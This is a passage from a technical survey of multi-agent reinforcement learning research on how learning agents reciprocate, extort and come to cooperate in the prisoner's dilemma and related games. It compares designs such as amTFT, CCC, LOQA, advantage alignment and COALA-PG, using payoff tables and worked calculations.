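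Learners exploited the unconditionally cooperative teacher. With the selfish teacher they also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the trained teacher reached most coins before an untrained learner could. With the amTFT teacher they learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than with the selfish teacher. In each case the learner adopted the behavior that the table above shows to be more profitable.

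This is a harder test of resistance to exploitation than a match against a fixed defector, because the learner can discover and exploit any weakness that benefits it. But the result covers only one game and one type of learner. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in Pong and failed. A learner there has to give weight to punishments that come much later, and their training method was unstable with such a long horizon. The learner in Coins also had many games in which to discover that taking the teacher's coins left it no better off. An agent that meets a reciprocator only once, already convinced that the reciprocator is easy to exploit, has no such training period.

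In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) show that a selfish learner's behavior in the prisoner's dilemma depends strongly on the teacher's strategy. Against most randomly chosen strategies, the learner's best response is to always defect, and it ends up with a high payoff by exploiting the teacher. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner eventually cooperates fully, but this can take a long time, and the teacher's payoff may fall along the way. Against tit-for-tat, the learner soon cooperates, and both payoffs rise throughout.

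Tit-for-tat works so well here because it keeps the two players' payoffs nearly equal. When the partner exploits it, tit-for-tat defects until the partner has cooperated once, and in that round the partner loses what it had gained. The number of times each player exploits the other can therefore differ by at most one. Over a long game, a learning partner can raise its own payoff only by raising tit-for-tat's as well.

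Tit-for-tat is one of the zero-determinant strategies, which fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the partner does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, such as one that holds the partner's payoff to half of the agent's own. A selfish learner still does best by cooperating with an extortionate agent, but two extortionate agents end up defecting against each other. McAvoy and colleagues therefore focused on equal payoffs.

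The enforcer is an algorithm that learns to keep payoffs equal in games where nobody has written down an equivalent of tit-for-tat. After each round, it adjusts its strategy so that its later moves cancel any gap between the players' rewards. It doesn't need a model of how its partner learns. With the standard payoffs, an enforcer that played 100 random opponents in turn learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat.

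In a harder version, several rounds without any payoff followed each round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the enforcer faced a selfish learner. Average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but in some runs the learner's payoffs stayed low, even though the enforcer had already made cooperation the most profitable choice. A reciprocator can therefore give its partner a reason to cooperate without the partner learning to do so.

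### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see every move its partner makes. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, removed this requirement by letting the agent judge its partner only by its own rewards. Their consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) uses the same two trained policies as amTFT. Let r₁ be the agent's average reward per round when both players cooperate, and r₂ its average when it cooperates with a defector. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above the threshold

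(1 − α) r₁ + α r₂

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is.

With a cooperative partner, both players' long-run average rewards provably reach the level of full cooperation. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection. Both results assume that long-run averages don't depend on how the game begins.

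CCC agents played Fishery, a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves them alone, they swim across, mature, and become worth 3 points to the other agent. In 22 test matches, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. In the tournaments, agents played partners they had not met in training, though these partners had learned by the same methods.

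### Bad luck and forgiveness

An agent that sees only results can mistake bad luck for defection. Suppose two traders each decide every round whether to send the other a parcel. Sending is cooperating and keeping the parcel is defecting, with the standard payoffs. One parcel in ten gets lost, and the trader expecting it can't tell whether it was sent. A trader who sends a parcel and receives nothing gets 0, just as if the other had defected. Steady cooperation therefore earns each trader an average of 2.7 points a round instead of 3.

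If both traders play tit-for-tat, lost parcels have the same effect as accidental defections, so both eventually stop sending for good and earn 1 point a round.

Generous tit-for-tat prevents this by overlooking some apparent defections. The trader always sends a parcel after receiving one, and after receiving nothing it still sends one with probability g. A trader who is sending will stop in the next round if a parcel goes missing and the other doesn't forgive it, and the retaliation then passes back and forth until someone does forgive. In the long run, each trader sends a parcel in a share of rounds equal to

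g / (g + 0.1(1 − g))

More forgiving traders are still easier to exploit, as the table of long-run averages per round shows. The last two columns show what a partner earns against a generous trader when it always sends and when it sends only every other round.

| Forgiveness (g) | Two generous traders send | Each of them earns | Partner that always sends | Partner that alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
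| 0% | 0% of the time | 1.00 | 2.43 | 2.12 |
| 10% | 53% | 2.12 | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| 20% | 71% | 2.40 | 2.48 | 2.43 |
| 30% | 81% | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 91% | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.89 |

Alternating becomes more profitable than cooperating once the trader forgives more than about 25% of missing parcels. Above that limit, an agent that judges the trader to be exploitable is right. The limit would be one third if no parcels were lost, and only 13% if one in five were. So as more parcels are lost, the traders need to forgive more but can safely forgive less.

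CCC deals with luck by averaging over the whole history. With α at 0.05, the traders' threshold is 2.565. If both have always sent their parcels, a trader's average is below this threshold 26% of the time after ten rounds, 7% after 100 and almost never after 1,000. (For short games, Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold from simulated games, using the lowest tenth of cooperative scores to allow for bad starts.)

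A more lenient threshold reduces early false alarms but makes the agent easier to exploit. With α at 0.5, the chance of a false alarm after ten rounds is only about 1 in 7,000. But a partner could defect in 40% of rounds and still keep the agent's average above the threshold, earning about 3.5 points a round instead of 2.7.

The long memory also makes it hard to restore cooperation. Suppose the traders have both defected for 100 rounds and one of them, playing CCC with α at 0.05, has an average reward of 1. If the other trader starts to cooperate, the CCC agent will keep defecting until its average passes 2.565, which takes about 77 rounds. Few partners would keep cooperating that long, and one that is trying to learn whether cooperation increases its reward will conclude that it doesn't. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent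 extra payoff, which they compare to giving flowers as an apology.

Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrated the effect of luck with a riskier form of Pong. When one player scores, the other loses 20 points with a probability of 10%, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but an agent may take a long time to notice that its partner is trying to score. In games of 1,000 time steps, a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating. Against amTFT, which responds to the partner's moves rather than their outcomes, the partner earned 2.5 points less by defecting. In ordinary Pong, where each defection reduces the other player's score immediately, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation.

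In another example from Peysakhovich and Lerer, a person chooses one of two dice to decide how to split some money. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually an uneven one. If the person picks the fairer die but it gives an uneven split, a CCC agent treats the person as a defector, whereas an agent that looks at intentions considers the choice of die. They conclude that a good agent will have to combine evidence about outcomes and intentions.

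### Partners that go on learning

Both designs fix the agent's policies before play starts. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché consider agents that are still learning while they interact. These agents may make a selfish move because they are exploring or haven't yet learned to cooperate, so punishing every selfish move would be a mistake.

Their solution is to judge the learning algorithm instead of the individual move. In their model, two principals, the people or organizations that deploy the agents, each choose a learning algorithm and receive the average reward their agent earns over the whole interaction. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could gain by deploying a different one. Many pairs can meet this condition, so the principals also need to agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of their rewards, and aim for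 an equilibrium that maximizes it.

Learning tit-for-tat is an attempt to build an agent that reciprocates. The agent learns a cooperative policy from the sum of the rewards, and a punishing policy trained only to lower the partner's reward. It also keeps two models of the partner. In one, the partner is learning the same cooperative policy while exploring at some unknown rate. The other is a flexible network fitted to what the partner has actually done.

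At the end of each 20-round episode, the agent compares how well the two models fit the partner's recent moves. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode. It announces the punishment, and a partner using the same algorithm neither retaliates nor learns from it. This prevents the cycle of mutual punishment that two amTFT agents could fall into, but only if both agents understand and believe the announcement.

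In the prisoner's dilemma and in Coins, two agents using learning tit-for-tat came to cooperate. Such agents also ended up cooperating with an exploiter that could simulate the test and defected only when it expected to go undetected. Against a naive learner, a learning tit-for-tat agent kept punishing, so both received low payoffs. The learner paired with the amTFT teacher, by contrast, came to cooperate.

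How strict the test for defection should be depends on the partner. Clifton and Riché ran the prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 rounds with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two lenient agents, which required strong evidence of defection before punishing, averaged −1.11 each. Two strict agents, which punished on weak evidence, did worse, averaging −1.28 and −1.20. But against an exploiter that knew its standard of evidence, the lenient agent averaged −1.41 and the exploiter −0.98. The strict agent averaged −0.91 against the same exploiter, which got −1.81 because it had assumed a more lenient test, another form of overestimating how exploitable a partner is.

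In the equilibrium of this game between principals, one principal deploys an exploiter 12% of the time, so learning tit-for-tat is only approximately a learning equilibrium over 4,000 rounds. But all the pairs converged to mutual cooperation by the end, which limits the loss to the early part of the interaction.

A more basic weakness is that each agent must know the other's rewards. A principal could misreport its rewards to shift the supposedly cooperative policy in its own favor. Clifton and Riché leave this problem open.

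### Agents that can read each other's policies

An agent that can read its partner's policy doesn't have to wait for a defection before responding. Early proposals had programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which fails if the two programs differ at all. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, builds on the ε-grounded fair bot, a more flexible design that he credits to Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, the bot cooperates. Otherwise, it predicts what its partner will do against it and makes the same move.

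When two such bots meet, the first predicts the second, which is predicting the first, and so on. At each level, the simulated bot has a chance ε of cooperating without making a prediction. The chain therefore ends after an average of 1/ε levels, and since every bot in it copies the move of the next, both cooperate. This works even if they meet only once. Against a defector, the bot defects except when it cooperates without predicting. With the standard payoffs and ε at 0.01, it earns 0.99 on average instead of 1. Lowering ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of predictions longer.

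Hutter then asked whether agents would learn such a policy. His agents could adjust how often they predicted their partner and how they responded to each prediction. Naive learners ended in mutual defection. LOLA agents, which account for their partner's next learning step, almost always cooperated when they assumed this step was about three times its real size. Their average payoff was 29.8, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. When both agents assumed the step was 30 times its real size, the average fell to 23.9.

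Naive learners did not keep cooperating even when Hutter started them close to the fair bot, and their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred learning steps. A partner that is nearly a fair bot retaliates against any defection it predicts, including a random one, so an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally. As both agents drift toward unconditional cooperation, they stop responding to what the other does, and defection becomes profitable. Similarly, Rubinstein's automata dropped the punishing state that they never used.

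Being able to predict a partner's actions can also be a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, an agent that predicts its partner will drive straight does best by swerving, so the partner gains by committing to drive straight. When one LOLA agent assumed a learning step three times as large as the other did, it averaged 33.0 and the other 9.8. A visible commitment to defect doesn't help against the fair bot in the prisoner's dilemma, because the bot defects in response. The protection therefore depends on the game as well as the agent.

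### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, extended the idea of the debit to agents that learn together. Their agents, called Reciprocators, start without a cooperative policy and receive a bonus, on top of their normal reward, for returning favors and harms.

The agent estimates how much each of its partner's moves changes its own expected reward, compared with what the partner usually does. This is the partner's influence on the agent, and the agent estimates its own influence on the partner in the same way. It keeps a balance b that changes every round:

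new b = old b + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

bonus = old b × agent's influence on the partner

Suppose the partner has just made the agent lose 2 points, so the balance b is −2. If the agent then makes the partner lose 1 point, its bonus is (−2) × (−1) = 2, and the balance rises to −1. Each act of retaliation moves the balance closer to zero, so the agent gradually loses its reason to punish. A positive balance gives it a reason to return favors in the same way.

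In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 with a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each. Reciprocators also resisted exploitation by a more powerful opponent, model-free opponent shaping, which trains beforehand on many runs against the same kind of learner. It averaged −0.65 against a naive learner, which got −1.88, but only −0.98 against a Reciprocator, which got −1.06.

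In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues reported a comparable figure of about 2 for LOLA agents that had to model their partners. A naive learner paired with a Reciprocator also learned to choose more coins of its own color, without collecting fewer coins overall.

However, a Reciprocator's cooperation with naive learners kept rising and falling in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where agents learned from sampled games. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the partner cooperates reliably, the Reciprocator comes to expect cooperation. The partner's cooperation then counts as having no influence, so the bonus shrinks and the Reciprocator starts to exploit the partner, as a naive learner would. The partner begins to defect in response, which restores the bonus and brings cooperation back. So a Reciprocator treats a reliable cooperator as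 exploitable until the partner defects. Comparing the partner with a fixed cooperative policy, as amTFT does, would avoid this, but the agent would need to have that policy from the start.

### What each design requires

The later designs remove some of amTFT's requirements but add others.

| Design | What it must observe | What it must compute | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | The state of the game and the partner's moves | Two trained policies and many simulated games, including the partner's rewards | Takes punishment for a new defection |
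| Enforcer | The state, both players' moves and rewards | A strategy that keeps payoffs equal, learned beforehand | The partner may not learn to cooperate |
| Generous tit-for-tat | The partner's last move or its result | One random choice | Exploitable if it forgives too often |
| CCC | Its own rewards and its own view of the game | Two trained policies and a threshold | Slow to detect exploitation and to restore cooperation |
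| Learning tit-for-tat | The state, both players' moves and rewards | Two policies, two models of the partner and a statistical test | Exploitable early on, or through misreported rewards |
| ε-grounded fair bot | The partner's policy | A chain of predictions about 1/ε levels long | Naive learning wears it away |
| Reciprocator | The state, both players' moves and rewards | Each player's influence on the other | Exploits partners whose cooperation it has come to expect |

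Most of these designs also depend on a shared idea of what cooperation is. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work well together and divide the rewards in the same way. This is reasonable in Coins, where each player has its own color. But if two agents share a single resource, and one aims for an equal split while the other aims for the largest total, each may see the other's attempt to cooperate as a defection and punish it. Better estimates of the partner's gains would not help, because the agents disagree about what those gains should be. The principals could agree in advance on what counts as cooperation, perhaps through contracts or mediators, but an agent that meets a stranger can't count on such an agreement.

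## Simulations of agents trained to influence each other

The agents in the last set of simulations reciprocate because their designers built in a rule for rewarding and punishing. Other researchers leave that rule out and train agents to earn as much as they can from partners that learn. These agents have an incentive to exploit their partners, and they usually do exploit naive learners. But when two of them meet and keep learning, they often end up cooperating.

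### The algebra of extortion

Extortion is one use of the zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. It gives one player the larger share of the gains from cooperation. With the standard payoffs, an extorter enforces this relationship between the two players' long-run averages, whatever its partner does:

own payoff − 1 = k × (partner's payoff − 1)

where k is greater than 1. Both players earn 1 a round from mutual defection, so the extorter gains k times as much as its partner from any improvement on that.

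The extorter only has to remember the last round. The formulas in Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give this strategy for k = 2:

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7/9 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 2/3 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 |

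If the partner always defects, both players average 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in three-quarters of the rounds and averages 3.5, while the partner averages 2.25. The extorter therefore gains 2.5 over the always-defect result, twice the partner's gain of 1.25. The partner does best to cooperate in every round, even though it would have averaged 3 with a fair player.

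An extorter assumes that its partner will give in. That is correct if the partner looks for its best response, but not if the partner keeps a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal over a long game, and the extorter's equation allows equal payoffs only when both are 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

Two extorters that never change their strategies also end up in mutual defection. Let x and y be their average payoffs. One enforces x − 1 = k(y − 1) and the other enforces y − 1 = m(x − 1), with k and m both greater than 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x − 1 = km(x − 1). Since km is greater than 1, x and y must both be 1, which is the payoff for mutual defection.

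The result can differ if they learn, because each extorter rewards the other for cooperating. Suppose two extorters, A and B, both with k = 2, are defecting against each other, and A cooperates once. A earns 0 in that round instead of 1. In the next round, A defects again and B cooperates with probability 2/3, in which case A earns 5. If B does cooperate, A cooperates with probability 2/3 in the round after that, and they keep alternating this way until both defect again. Ignoring discounting, A gains 3 points on average compared with continued mutual defection, and B gains 6. If B were a permanent defector, A would lose 1 point by cooperating once.

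So two extorters that adjust their strategies both have a reason to cooperate more. This calculation covers only a single offer, and finding out whether learning continues all the way to full cooperation requires simulations.

### Steering a partner with less computation

LOLA's shaping term requires second derivatives and a model of the partner's learning rule, and the computation needed grows with each additional step the agent tries to anticipate.

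*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids the derivatives by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game. In each move of the larger game, the agent chooses a strategy for the next episode, which is a full run of the ordinary game. The agent receives the payoff from that episode, the partner updates its strategy in its own way, and the agent chooses again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this continues for 100 updates before a new partner starts from scratch. The agent can then learn by ordinary trial and error which choices lead the partner to learn something that raises the agent's payoff.

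Lu and colleagues' agents learned to extort naive learners when they trained with them, and also learned to exploit LOLA agents. Two such agents could learn to cooperate with each other, but learning together from scratch was unstable and depended heavily on their starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with the other shaping agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which training with naive learners commonly leads to exploitation and training with another shaper leads to reciprocity.

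Model-free shaping doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns, but the agent has to go through the partner's learning process many times. In small games the agent also sees the partner's exact strategy after every episode, while in larger games it has to work from a record of past play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method, which originally separated shaping the partner from playing the game.

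*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaced the larger game with an assumption about how the partner chooses its moves. Under this assumption, the partner estimates the total reward from each move, as a Q-learner does, and chooses each move with probability proportional to e raised to that estimate. An agent can't set these estimates, but its responses affect how much the partner's moves actually earn.

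In the simplified version of LOLA's game, if the agent ignores what its partner does, the partner loses 1 point each time it cooperates. Under LOQA's assumption, the partner then cooperates 27% of the time. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner gains 0.92 points by cooperating and does so 72% of the time. The agent can therefore detect the advantage of reciprocating without simulating any learning steps, and the calculation takes about as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning.

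LOQA agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues report that training took two hours, compared with eight for proximal LOLA. Two LOQA agents earned 0.30 per step on average, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators earned. Against an agent that takes every coin, a LOQA agent earned −0.05 and a proximal LOLA agent −0.03, so neither let a defector exploit it much.

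LOQA's advantage was larger on bigger grids, where an agent needs several steps to retaliate and is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Every LOQA run met the strictest standard on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three runs met it on a 7 by 7 grid. No run of proximal LOLA or model-free opponent shaping met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. Aghajohari and colleagues set this standard with LOQA's higher scores in mind, which makes the comparison less impressive, but LOQA also reached the easier standards at least ten times faster.

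Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that LOQA agents in the prisoner's dilemma became less likely to retaliate against a defection after enough training, when nearly every game consisted of uninterrupted cooperation. This could affect how long cooperation lasts. Rubinstein's automata lost their unused punishments because each state carried a penalty. LOQA has no such penalty, so a lack of practice seems to be enough to weaken retaliation. In the Coin Game, the researchers had each agent train partly with earlier versions of itself, drawn from a store of up to 10,000, and this made the agents both more cooperative with each other and harder to exploit.

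LOQA assumes that a partner chooses moves according to their estimated rewards. If the partner doesn't, a LOQA agent will overestimate how far the partner will yield to its steering, just as a LOLA agent does with a partner that isn't a naive learner.

### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's calculation to one extra term in a standard learning rule. An advantage is how much more a player can expect to earn after a particular set of moves than it expected beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

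A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has done better than expected so far, and recent rounds count more. The agent then favors moves that benefit the partner. If the agent has done worse than expected, it favors moves that harm the partner.

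Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, as in LOLA's game, and both players have been cooperating at random half the time. Cooperating then puts the agent 0.5 points below its average and the partner 1 point above its own. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and count only one earlier round. If the partner cooperated in that round, the agent did 1 point better than average, so the adjusted advantage of cooperating now is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1, or 0.31. If the partner defected, it is −0.5 − 0.81, or −1.31. The agent therefore learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after its partner cooperates and defecting after its partner defects.

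Duque and colleagues found that agents whose neural networks saw the full history of a 16-round game did learn something close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA and LOQA work through similar products of the two players' advantages. The new rule doesn't need LOLA's imagined learning steps or LOQA's derivatives of the partner's estimated rewards, but the agent still needs the partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the rule to more than two players by summing the extra term over all the other players.

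In the Coin Game, the trained agents cooperated with each other and did not let a permanent defector exploit them. They also cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, although exploiting it would have earned them more reward. Most of the reward-learning agents described so far would have exploited it. These results are encouraging for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, though unconditional cooperators and defectors are only the two simplest kinds. Duque and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results in two larger games. One is a version of the Negotiation Game, in which agents bargain over how to divide a set of items. The other is Commons Harvest Open, in which agents gain in the short term by overharvesting a shared resource.

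Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term disappears at a Nash equilibrium, so it can't push agents away from one. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so, as with Stable Opponent Shaping, the term may not help agents that start there to escape.

### How extortion of naive learners turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues' 2024 study explains why agents that learn to exploit can come to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A naive learner updates its strategy after every episode. A learning-aware agent updates only after a long series of episodes and tries to maximize its total payoff over the series, so it can account for how its behavior affects the learner's updates.

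The first simulations used simple strategies of five probabilities, for which a computer can calculate the payoffs exactly. Agents that trained only with naive learners became extorters, even when they had started by always defecting. An agent that always defects teaches a naive learner to defect, which leaves both with nothing. If the agent sometimes cooperates after its partner has cooperated, the learner finds that cooperating raises its own payoff, and the agent can then take most of the gains. The strategies these agents learned were close to those given by Press and Dyson's formulas.

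The researchers then put two of these extorters together and let them continue learning. Both shifted from extortion to cooperation. A learning-aware agent keeps the same parameters throughout a series of episodes, so neither could teach the other anything within a series. Each instead learned the most profitable response to an extorter, which is to cooperate more.

This sequence works only if the agents first learn extortion. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them ever saw a partner learn and so none could discover that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. In a mixed group, each agent trains with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Agents gain by moving from defection to extortion because of the naive learners, and then from extortion to cooperation because of the other learning-aware agents.

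The mixture also makes permanent mutual defection unstable. Two agents that began with only about a 1% chance of cooperating in any situation first learned to extort naive learners, and later learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that began with tit-for-tat also abandoned it, because other strategies were faster at teaching naive learners to cooperate, but these agents still cooperated fully with each other.

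The same analysis explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates how its partner will learn, starting from the partner's current strategy. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of simulated learning steps, up to 20. Pairs of agents cooperated when they simulated only a few steps, but their payoffs fell when they simulated many, because each tried to extort the other and neither gave in. They hadn't become permanent defectors, since one of them successfully extorted a new naive learner.

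Here the agents overestimate each other's exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Each plans as if its partner will keep making concessions for 20 steps, while its partner plans the same way. The Tandem game showed that LOLA could fail like this in principle, and Hutter's LOLA agents also did worse when they assumed very large steps. Meulemans and colleagues improved the results by adding a term that makes each agent respond to its partner as it is now, without assuming any further learning.

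### Shaping a partner that learns from many games at once

The researchers next trained neural networks on sampled games. A naive learner plays 16 games in parallel and updates from their average, so one cooperative move in one game has only a small effect on what it learns, but that effect reaches all 16 of its later games.

Meulemans and colleagues' training rule, COALA-PG, corrects for this by dividing the reward from the agent's current episode by 16 before adding the average reward from later episodes. Without this correction, the agent gives the current episode 16 times too much weight. Current rewards favor defection, while the benefits of teaching the partner to cooperate come later. With the training rule from model-free opponent shaping, which lacks the correction, the whole group fell into mutual defection. (Lu and colleagues' own agents had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma,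 but with payoffs calculated exactly.)

Each series consisted of 20 episodes of ten rounds, and three-quarters of an agent's partners were naive learners. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they had. Agents trained only with naive learners steered them toward cooperation early in the series and exploited them toward the end.

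In another test, agents trained with COALA-PG faced agents trained with the uncorrected rule. Both sides averaged about 0.85 per round, where full cooperation earns 1, even though the uncorrected agents defected when they trained with other uncorrected agents and naive learners. So training only one side with COALA-PG can be enough to produce cooperation. However, the two sides had trained together, so neither was facing an unfamiliar partner.

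Meulemans and colleagues also tried a larger game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples on a small grid. Apples stop growing if the nearby river becomes too polluted, so someone has to spend time cleaning it, and each player would rather the other did. Either player can freeze the other for five time steps. When COALA-PG agents trained with naive learners, they got the learners to do much more of the cleaning. When COALA-PG agents also trained with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with the other rules.

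These agents don't meet all four tests of robust cooperation, because they cooperate with partners as capable as themselves but exploit naive learners that would have been willing to cooperate. This didn't always leave the naive learners worse off. In CleanUp-lite, they earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the other rules. But the agents need exploitable partners during training to learn to cooperate, and they can still exploit such partners when training ends.

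### Replacing naive learners with varied fixed partners

Training with learners that update thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether adaptation within a single game could replace these updates. An agent with in-context learning can adapt to its partner's strategy during a game, using the history it has seen and without changing its parameters. The parameters themselves change slowly from game to game.

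Their games lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Each learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had and had to infer this from the moves.

Most of these random strategies give an agent little reason to cooperate. If they responded only to the agent's last move, the agent would do better by cooperating when its partner was more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. This would be true of one random strategy in eight. The agent therefore can't do well by treating every partner the same way, and has to find out whether its partner reciprocates.

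Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the agent's moves according to how much better or worse they turned out than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the next moves in a game, including the agent's own, and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and makes the moves that lead to higher rewards somewhat more likely. The network then learns from the new games.

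Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other without needing access to their partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. Each result is an average over ten runs. But PPI needed about 800,000 games for a small network, including 200,000 between random fixed strategies before the agent started to learn.

### From best response to extortion to cooperation

To find out why the agents cooperated, Weis and colleagues first trained a PPI agent only with random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, it quickly identified each one and settled on the best response within the game.

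They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by making cooperation the frozen agent's most profitable response. When trained with PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from full mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent earned. In a separate run of the same experiment with A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25. Its behavior was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated way to manipulate its particular partner.

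Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two of the extorters against each other. Each extorter also adapted during the game, so each gradually pushed the other toward cooperation. Training then reinforced the change, and the PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defecting. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

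In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. Partway through training, before the agents had settled on cooperation, both kinds tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later in it. When they recognized a fixed partner that didn't reciprocate, they mostly defected. This supports Weis and colleagues' explanation, because signs of extortion appear in the mixed group as well as in the separate stages.

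### What happens when agents know who they are playing

Weis and colleagues ran two variations, and the agents ended in mutual defection in both. In one, they removed the random fixed strategies, so agents trained only with another learner. (PPI's network had first trained on games between fixed strategies, and they also replaced those with games of purely random moves.) In the other, they kept the mixture of partners but told the agent at the start of each game whether its partner was a learner and, if not, the exact probabilities it used.

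More accurate information can destroy cooperation because an agent that knows when it is playing a learner can treat those games as a separate problem. It can look up the best response to every fixed strategy and learn separately what works best against learners. In games against learners, it is then in much the same position as an agent that never met a fixed strategy. Son and colleagues also found that identities could reduce cooperation, but for a different reason, and a longer record of past moves largely solved that problem.

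Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents cooperate because they have to infer their partner's strategy during play. Kreps and colleagues' theory suggests another explanation, which the two variations don't rule out. If some unlabeled partners reciprocate, a self-interested agent gains by behaving like one of them, because its partner will then find it worthwhile to cooperate. Both variations remove that benefit. With labels, the partner already knows it is facing a learner, and without the fixed strategies, no genuine reciprocators are left to imitate. The frozen-agent experiment is direct evidence that extortion occurs, but both mechanisms could contribute to cooperation in the full mixture.

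The result depends on agents not knowing who their partners are. Deployed agents may well know, because a platform might tell them the other party's name or underlying model. The experiment gives no reason to expect that training would produce cooperation in that case.

### How widely the agents were tested

Weis and colleagues describe the cooperation as robust, but they tested it in only one game, with one payoff table and one length. The fixed partners responded only to the previous round, and the test strategies came from the same family as the training strategies. That family includes tit-for-tat and grim trigger but not tit-for-two-tats, which has to remember two rounds. An agent that has only met partners that respond to the previous round might, like the probing agent earlier, overestimate how exploitable tit-for-two-tats is.

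The study also doesn't report games with learners from a separate training run, or measure how long a pair takes to recover from an accidental defection. The agents practiced against unpredictable moves, because few of the random strategies responded the same way every time. This probably makes the agents less sensitive to a single defection than grim trigger. But a tolerant agent may also let an exploiter defect occasionally, and the study didn't measure this for agents that had finished training in the mixture.

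The other methods have a little more evidence in these respects:

| Method | Exploiters | Partners not met in training | Games other than the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOQA | Permanent defectors | Permanent defectors and cooperators, and agents trained by other methods | Coin Game, on several grid sizes |
| Advantage alignment | Permanent defectors | Permanent defectors and cooperators | Coin Game, Negotiation Game and Commons Harvest Open |
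| COALA-PG | Other shaping agents, met in training | Not tested | CleanUp-lite |
| In-context inference | Fixed strategies and learning extorters | New strategies from the training family | None |

Cooperation without labels, parameters or known payoffs is the most promising result for agents that see little of their partners, but it also has the least evidence of carrying over to anything new.

### Accurate beliefs or submission to pressure

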